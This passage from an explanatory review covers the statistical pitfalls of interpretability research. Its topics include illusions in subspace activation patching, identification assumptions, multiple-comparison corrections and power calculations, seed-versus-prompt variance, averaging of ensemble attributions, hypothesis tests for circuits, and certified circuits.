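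Sparse autoencoders had a similar problem in practical use. In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues and a team at Google DeepMind both reported that probes built on autoencoder features did not beat simple baselines. Méloux and colleagues cite the Kantamneni paper among the evidence that autoencoders often fail to generalise across settings or tasks. Scores for how well a description fits a feature don't test whether the feature is useful to a classifier. A feature can have a clear description without being the best input for a classifier, so these results count against the features' usefulness more than their existence.

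### A pathway that only patching switches on

Activation patching usually replaces a component's whole activation. Subspace patching changes only its value along one direction v, where v has length 1:

h_new = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

A subspace patch replaces the component of an activation h along a direction v with the matching component of h′, the activation from another prompt. Researchers often find v by training it so that the patch has the desired effect on the model's output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can have exactly the predicted effect even when v doesn't correspond to anything the model normally uses.

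Their simplest example is a network that returns its input x. It has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and its output is

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only h₃ carries the signal to the output, because h₁ has no effect on the output and h₂ is always zero. Suppose the input is 1, and the researcher patches in values from a run where the input was 5, along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. This adds 2 to both units, so the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching h₃ alone would also give 5, but the first patch produces it by using the difference in h₁ between the two runs to activate h₂, which is normally zero.

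Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, for which the model uses information about whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier work had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8, so the researchers trained a direction there to control this information and, for comparison, another in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's logit difference in favour of the right name. Values above 100% mean that the patched model preferred the wrong name on average.

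| What the patch changed | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| Trained direction | 47% | 141% |
| Trained direction without its inert part | 14% | 128% |

The inert part of the MLP direction is the part that the layer's output weights cancel. In the residual stream, it is the part that does not affect the three main heads for copying the right name. If the model uses the signal a direction carries, removing the inert part should make little difference to the patch's effect. In the MLP, removing it eliminated most of the effect, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, patching the full direction, the direction without its inert part, and the whole stream had similar effects, which suggests that subspace patching had found a signal the model uses there.

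Dormant pathways may also explain why ROME can edit facts at so many layers. Makelov and colleagues showed that a ROME edit acts much like an intervention along one direction of an MLP. When they removed the inert part of that direction, the intervention's success fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore work through a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't contain the fact.

Extra pathways can also cause the opposite mistake. Méloux and colleagues describe experiments in which removing an apparently important component didn't change the model's behaviour, because other pathways could produce the same result. An analyst might wrongly conclude that the component does nothing.

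### Was the patching result just a weak effect?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) offered weak signal as an alternative explanation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They had developed the method for finding such directions. They closely reproduced the main GPT-2 results but disagreed with Makelov et al. about what those results mean.

The MLP patch reduced the logit difference by 47% but changed the model's answer only about 4% of the time, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. A patch in the residual stream changed the answer about 70% of the time. They also warn that a large percentage reduction can correspond to a tiny change in behaviour. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same.

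Makelov and colleagues had defended the logit difference by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components that each reduced the difference by about half could together change the answer. They had also tested the direction on names and sentence templates absent from its training data. It still had an effect there, so the effect isn't noise, though it may be small.

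The problem also arises with large effects. In tests of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, patches along trained directions often changed the answer completely, and the effect again disappeared without the inert part. The reply's main objection here is overfitting, because the researchers trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that works for one pair shows little about how the model recalls facts in general.

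The reply also questions the test for inert parts. In the small example network, raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so part of the direction for h₃ counts as inert. Removing that part cuts the effect of patching h₃ by 80%, although h₃ is the unit that carries the signal. The misleading direction loses only 60% of its effect by the same calculation, so the test would rank the two directions in the wrong order.

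This objection weakens the test as a general definition of an illusion, but the GPT-2 result has other support. Patching the whole MLP didn't have the expected effect, and earlier work had found no significant role for that layer. Most likely, the trained direction used a dormant pathway, with an effect too small to change most answers. Wu, Geiger and colleagues see such pathways as interesting facts about how networks represent information, but finding one doesn't show how the model does the task without the patch.

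### Claims that depend on unstated assumptions

Patching can show what happens when a researcher changes an activation, but that result alone doesn't show that the model normally works that way. To conclude that it does, researchers need assumptions, such as that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway. Lin and Liu (2026) call these identification assumptions and argue in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that papers should state them.

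They examined ten interpretability papers on circuits, autoencoders, probes and related methods. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part; the other four didn't state any. Five papers treated a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without explaining what else had to be true, and three did so in part. The two papers that clearly distinguished the measure from the claim were both about the failures of interpretability methods, and one was the paper by Makelov and colleagues.

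The audit gives examples of a problem but can't show how common it is, because Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately rather than at random. Only one person classified them. Lin and Liu extended the audit to 30 papers, with two people reading only the abstracts and basic details such as title and year. Neither reader found a dedicated section on assumptions, but an abstract wouldn't contain one. Between 19 and 26 of these papers seemed to use a measure in place of stated assumptions, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements. The readers agreed only moderately on this question (Cohen's kappa = 0.43).

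A missing section makes a finding harder to test, because other researchers have to work out which conditions matter, but it doesn't make the finding false. Lin and Liu give the example of early sparse autoencoder papers, some of which attributed a model's behaviour to individual features without stating the assumption that these were the model's basic units. Leask and colleagues later found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data, which is hard to reconcile with that assumption.

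Barez and colleagues describe wider calls for interpretability claims to be reproducible and falsifiable. Lin and Liu propose that researchers state in their papers whether they are making a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it and list its assumptions. They also want researchers to test at least one assumption and explain how the conclusions would change if it were false.

The assumptions behind the original indirect object circuit in GPT-2 include that the circuit contains all the relevant pathways, that patching doesn't activate others, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Testing more prompts would measure the effects more precisely, but wouldn't show whether any of these assumptions is true.

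## How can a weak but real signal be told from noise?

Much of the noise in interpretability results is ordinary sampling error, which standard statistics can handle. Suppose an analyst studies a weak model with 144 attention heads, the number in GPT-2 small. The analyst switches off one head at a time and records how much the logit difference changes on each prompt.

### Checking the model against chance

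Before looking at the heads, the analyst should check that the model is not just guessing. If it picks the right one of two names on 55 of 100 prompts, the standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45/100), or about 5 percentage points. The 95% interval, about 1.96 standard errors either way, is 45% to 65%. This includes the 50% expected from guessing, so the model may be guessing. With 550 right out of 1,000, the interval is 52% to 58%, which rules out guessing.

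A model that gets 30 of 100 prompts right has a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 39%. The whole interval is below 50%, so the model picks the wrong name more often than chance, as Pythia did early in training, and there is a mechanism to look for. An interval that includes 50% is inconclusive. The model may have learned nothing, two mechanisms may cancel out, or there may be too few prompts to tell. More prompts would help only in the last case.

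The baseline can also be higher than one divided by the number of options, because a model that always answers "A" scores 60% if "A" is the correct answer to 60% of the questions.

### Counting the comparisons

When the analyst tests each head at the 5% level, a head that does nothing has a 1 in 20 chance of looking significant. Testing 144 such heads produces about 7 false hits on average (144 × 0.05). If the search returns ten hits, most of them could be false. Testing many brain locations in this way made a dead salmon appear to respond to emotional photos in an fMRI study.

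The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 144 heads, the threshold becomes 0.05/144, or 0.00035, so a head's effect has to be 3.58 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. For the 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, a connection's effect has to be about 4.8 standard errors from zero.

An analyst who can accept a few false hits can use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the heads' p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, at position k, that is no larger than 0.05 × k/144. The analyst keeps the head with that p-value and all those before it. If the tests are independent, on average at most 5% of the hits will be false.

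A correction for multiple comparisons covers only the comparisons the analyst counts. Trying three metrics and four kinds of corrupted prompt on each of 144 heads makes 1,728 comparisons, even if the paper reports only one combination.

Selecting the strongest heads also exaggerates their effects. Suppose no head matters and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1. The highest of the 144 estimates will average about 0.26, but that head's estimates on new prompts will average zero. Méloux and colleagues describe a similar problem in neuroscience, where analyses that were not independent produced spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behaviour.

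The analyst should therefore select heads on one set of prompts and measure them on another, as Dahiya and Blondin did with Pythia's copying heads. This also makes the correction milder. If 21 heads are selected, the second set involves only 21 tests, so the threshold is 0.05/21, or 0.0024. The two sets should use different names and sentence templates so that a quirk of one template can't appear in both.

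### How many prompts are enough?

Let d be a head's average effect divided by the standard deviation of that effect across prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% level, the analyst needs about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84)/d)²

independent prompts. The 1.96 is the significance threshold, and the 0.84 provides the 80% chance, which statisticians call the power of the test. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations needs (2.8/0.2)², or 196 prompts. Half that effect needs four times as many.

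Correcting for many comparisons takes fewer extra prompts than one might expect. Detecting the same effect takes about 490 prompts with the Bonferroni threshold for 144 heads, and about 800 with the threshold for all 32,491 connections.

A study that is too small will usually miss the effect, and will exaggerate it when it finds it. With 50 prompts, the standard error is 0.14 standard deviations, so an estimate has to reach 0.28 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.2, the estimate will be significant only 29% of the time, and will then be at least 39% too high.

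The coefficient of variation is 1/d, ignoring the sign of the effect. An analyst therefore needs only about eight prompts to detect an effect from a connection with a coefficient of 1, or slightly more with the adjustment for very small samples, even though a coefficient of 1 sounds very noisy. Ranking similar connections takes many more prompts. If two connections have average effects of 1.00 and 0.98, and their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the analyst needs about 39,000 prompts to tell which effect is larger.

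These numbers assume independent prompts, and prompts built from the same template are not independent. If each template supplies m prompts and the correlation between their effects is ρ, the effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 1,000 prompts, 50 from each of 20 templates, with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 5.9. They are equivalent to only 169 independent prompts, fewer than the 196 needed. Writing more templates would help more than putting new names into the old ones.

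### More prompts or more seeds?

If the claim is about a training recipe, the analyst also has to allow for differences between models trained with different seeds. Suppose the true effect has a standard deviation of σₛ between seeds, and single prompts have a standard deviation of σₚ within a model. With k models and n prompts for each, the standard error of the average effect is

√(σₛ²/k + σₚ²/(kn))

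Suppose the standard deviation is σₛ = 0.3 across models and σₚ = 1.0 across prompts. Running 1,000 prompts on one model gives a standard error of √(0.09 + 0.001), or about 0.30. Running 100 prompts on each of ten models uses the same total number of prompts and gives √(0.009 + 0.001), or 0.10. Even a million prompts on the single model would leave the error at about 0.30, because extra prompts on one model don't measure how other models differ.

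The formula assumes that each model gets its own prompts. If all ten models share the same 100 prompts and respond to them in the same way, the error can be as high as 0.14.

With few models, the analyst must also estimate the variation between seeds from very little data, which widens the interval. For ten models, the 95% interval is ±2.26 standard errors, or ±0.23. For three models with 333 prompts each, it is ±4.30 standard errors, or ±0.76.

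For a yes-or-no finding, the analyst can count the retrained models that show it. If all ten have a certain kind of head, then with 95% confidence at least 74% of models trained this way have it, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. If only three models were retrained and all three have it, the lower bound drops to 37%.

An auditor making a claim about one deployed model doesn't need to retrain it with more seeds. The claim doesn't extend to other models, so the between-seed term drops out, and 1,000 prompts give a standard error of about 0.03. But if the finding depends on a sparse autoencoder, the auditor should still retrain the autoencoder with new seeds, because its training adds randomness that doesn't come from the model.

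### When averaging over models helps

Averaging attributions over several models makes them more stable. *Uncovering expression signatures of synergistic drug response* (Janizek, Dincer and colleagues, 2021) tests whether it also makes them more accurate. The researchers created 240 datasets, some with artificial inputs and others with real gene-activity measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. They generated all the outcomes from inputs they had chosen, so they knew which inputs mattered. They scored each importance ranking by how early those inputs appeared, with 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

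When the inputs were independent and the outcome was a simple weighted sum, all five methods scored perfectly. With real gene data and a non-linear outcome, all five tended to do poorly, and their scores varied widely. Explaining an ensemble of models instead of a single model raised the average score and reduced the variation. On the gene data, the improvement was significant in all four comparisons, which covered linear models, boosted trees and neural networks.

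Averaging importance scores across models helps because different models pick up different chance correlations. Suppose an important gene scores 0.3 in each of ten models, while each model gives 0.4 to a different irrelevant gene and zero to the other irrelevant genes. An irrelevant gene ranks first in every model, but the important gene averages 0.3 across the ten and each irrelevant gene averages only 0.04. Averaging will not remove a gene that seems important in every model because of a persistent correlation.

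Choosing the most accurate model was less reliable. Accuracy helped identify the best type of model, but Janizek and colleagues found no significant relation between accuracy and ranking quality among 20 models of the same type. With so few models, a correlation would have to be about 0.6 to have an 80% chance of being detected, so they could easily have missed a weaker one.

The researchers then explained an ensemble of 100 boosted-tree models that predicted how well pairs of drugs work together on tumour cells from 285 leukaemia patients. Many of the highest-ranked genes were related to how blood cells mature. Nobody knows the true gene ranking for these data, so the tests with known answers are better evidence that averaging works.

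How much averaging helps depends on the task. In *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations*, an ensemble raised a measure of agreement between explanations by 0.35 on a task with two classes and 24 inputs, but by only 0.07 on one with five classes and 64 inputs. A higher score on this measure does not show that the explanations are right.

### When an average describes no model

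Averaging can mislead when equally accurate models rely on different inputs. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) trained neural networks on a German credit-risk dataset. Networks with similar accuracy shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most important inputs.

Suppose half of the models rely only on income and the other half only on savings. Averaged across the models, each input has an importance of 0.5, although no model uses both. This average may be reasonable as a claim about credit risk, because both inputs predict it, but it would be a false explanation of why one of these models refused a loan.

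The average would be correct if the bank deployed the ensemble. SHAP values are additive, so averaging them over ten models gives the SHAP values of a model that averages the ten predictions, as long as the analyst uses the same reference data for all ten.

An analyst should look at the spread of the models' scores before averaging them. If the scores form separate groups, describing each group and reporting how many models belong to it is more informative than giving an average. Mechanisms should also be described separately for each group. For example, small networks can learn either of two algorithms for modular addition, and a description that blended the two circuits would be wrong for both kinds of network.

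### Testing a circuit against random circuits

Comparing a trained network with randomised ones tests whether training produced a finding, but a circuit also needs comparing with other parts of the same trained network. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) presents tests for this and applies them to six published circuits. Two were synthetic, from networks built to run a known program. The other four came from trained models and covered the indirect object task, the later-year task, induction, and predicting variable names in Python documentation (docstrings).

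One test checks whether a circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. Each comparison uses 100 random circuits. A circuit that is better than exactly 90% of all random circuits would beat 95 or more of those 100 about 5.8% of the time, and 96 or more about 2.4% of the time, so a circuit must beat at least 96 to pass at the 5% level. The indirect object and later-year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits as large as 90% of the model. The induction and docstring circuits did better than random circuits 30% of the model's size.

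The researchers also tested how close each circuit came to an ideal one:

| Test | Requirement | Circuits from trained models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit and the full model outperform each other about equally often | None |
| Independence | Without the circuit, the rest of the network's score is unrelated to the full model's | Induction |
| Minimality | Every connection matters more than a random extra one would | Induction, docstring |

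Both synthetic circuits passed all three tests. Circuits that failed the minimality test were often much larger than necessary. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the later-year circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect object circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than it seems, because a circuit passes when the test fails to find a problem. Shi and colleagues did not study how often a bad circuit would pass. Under their tolerance, a circuit counts as equivalent if it beats the model on 40 to 60% of prompts. A circuit that beats the model on only 3 of 10 prompts could still pass, because a circuit with a true rate of 40% would do that badly 38% of the time. A stricter rule would require the whole 95% interval for the rate to lie between 40% and 60%, which takes about 100 prompts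 even if the circuit beats the model on exactly half of them.

Méloux and colleagues point out that these tests evaluate a fixed circuit. A circuit can therefore pass them even if a search on other prompts would have found a different one.

### What Certified Circuits guarantees

*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a guarantee about how much a circuit depends on the examples used to find it. The method works with any circuit search:

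1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p, and run the search on the rest.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the search selects each component.
3. Keep a component if the search selects it in significantly more than a share τ of the runs, such as 95%. Rule it out if the search leaves it out equally consistently, and otherwise abstain.

The method guesses each decision using one set of random deletions and tests it using another, with a Bonferroni correction across all the components. But both rounds use the same examples, so the analyst still needs new prompts to measure the circuit's effect.

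The guarantee covers any combination of up to r added, removed or replaced examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ)/log p, rounded down

If p is 0.6, an edited example is missing from 60% of the runs, so it can change at most 40% of the votes. A component with 95% of the votes would keep at least 55%, which is still a majority. Two edits could change up to 64% of the votes and overturn the majority, so r is 1.

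According to the theorem, every decision to keep or rule out a component stays the same after such edits, with 99.9% confidence. But the argument above only shows that a majority stays a majority. A component that drops from 95% to 55% no longer meets the 95% threshold, so certifying the circuit again on the edited dataset could leave that component out.

A guarantee against many edits also requires deleting most of the data. The language experiments used 100 prompts and deletion rates of 95 or 99%, which gave values of r from 8 to 59. At 99%, a run keeps one prompt on average, and about 37% of runs keep none. Most of the image experiments used 50 images per class and guaranteed stability against only one edit. Larger guarantees worked well with 1,000 images per class.

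The researchers also repeated the procedure with 40 random seeds on 100 classes of images, and the resulting circuits had a mean overlap of 0.973. This is far above the 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues proposed as a standard for stability, but it is a much narrower test. The network and the images stayed the same, and the seeds changed only which images the method deleted. Each decision used 1,000 runs, so only components close to the threshold are likely to change between seeds. The result is therefore not evidence that a retrained network would have the same circuit.

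The certified circuits were often smaller than ordinary ones. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, they reached the same accuracy with 58% fewer connections. Their accuracy on images is harder to interpret. On photographs chosen to fool image classifiers, the certified circuits scored 94%, while the full network scored 7%. But each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so it could score 100% by giving that class as the answer every time.

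### Stability is not truth

A biased method can give repeatable results. Suppose the true effect is zero, but a method overestimates every effect by 0.5. With ten seeds and a standard error of 0.1, the analyst will get an estimate near 0.5 and a confidence interval that excludes zero. With 1,000 seeds, the interval will be ten times narrower, but the estimate will still be wrong by about 0.5.

Measures of stability can't detect this. Sengupta and colleagues score the reliability of an explanation as

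1/(1 + Δ)

where Δ is the average change in the explanation after small changes to the input, model or data. A method that gave every input the same importance, whatever the model did, would have a Δ of 0 and a perfect score of 1. Sengupta and colleagues say that their index is meant to complement tests of faithfulness and correctness, not replace them. Some of the most reliable methods in their experiments measured statistical dependence across a whole dataset and could not explain individual predictions at all.

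Agreement between models has the same weakness. Black and colleagues proposed ensembles that give an answer only when a statistically significant majority of the models agree. With two possible answers and a 5% significance level, at least nine of ten models would have to agree. They note that training may still consistently produce the same wrong answer in some cases.

In medicine, a shared bias often comes from the data. *Understanding Biomedical Machine Learning Models* (Janizek, 2022) describes a classifier that seemed good at detecting pneumonia in X-rays from two hospital systems. It had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, because pneumonia was more common at one than at the other, and its performance dropped significantly on X-rays from a third hospital. Retraining it on the same X-rays with new seeds would probably have led to the same shortcut each time, and averaging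 the explanations would have made the shortcut look more certain.

Another classifier detected hip fractures partly from patient details, such as age, and from details of the imaging process, such as the scanner model. When researchers rebalanced the test set so that these details no longer predicted fractures, the classifier did no better than chance.
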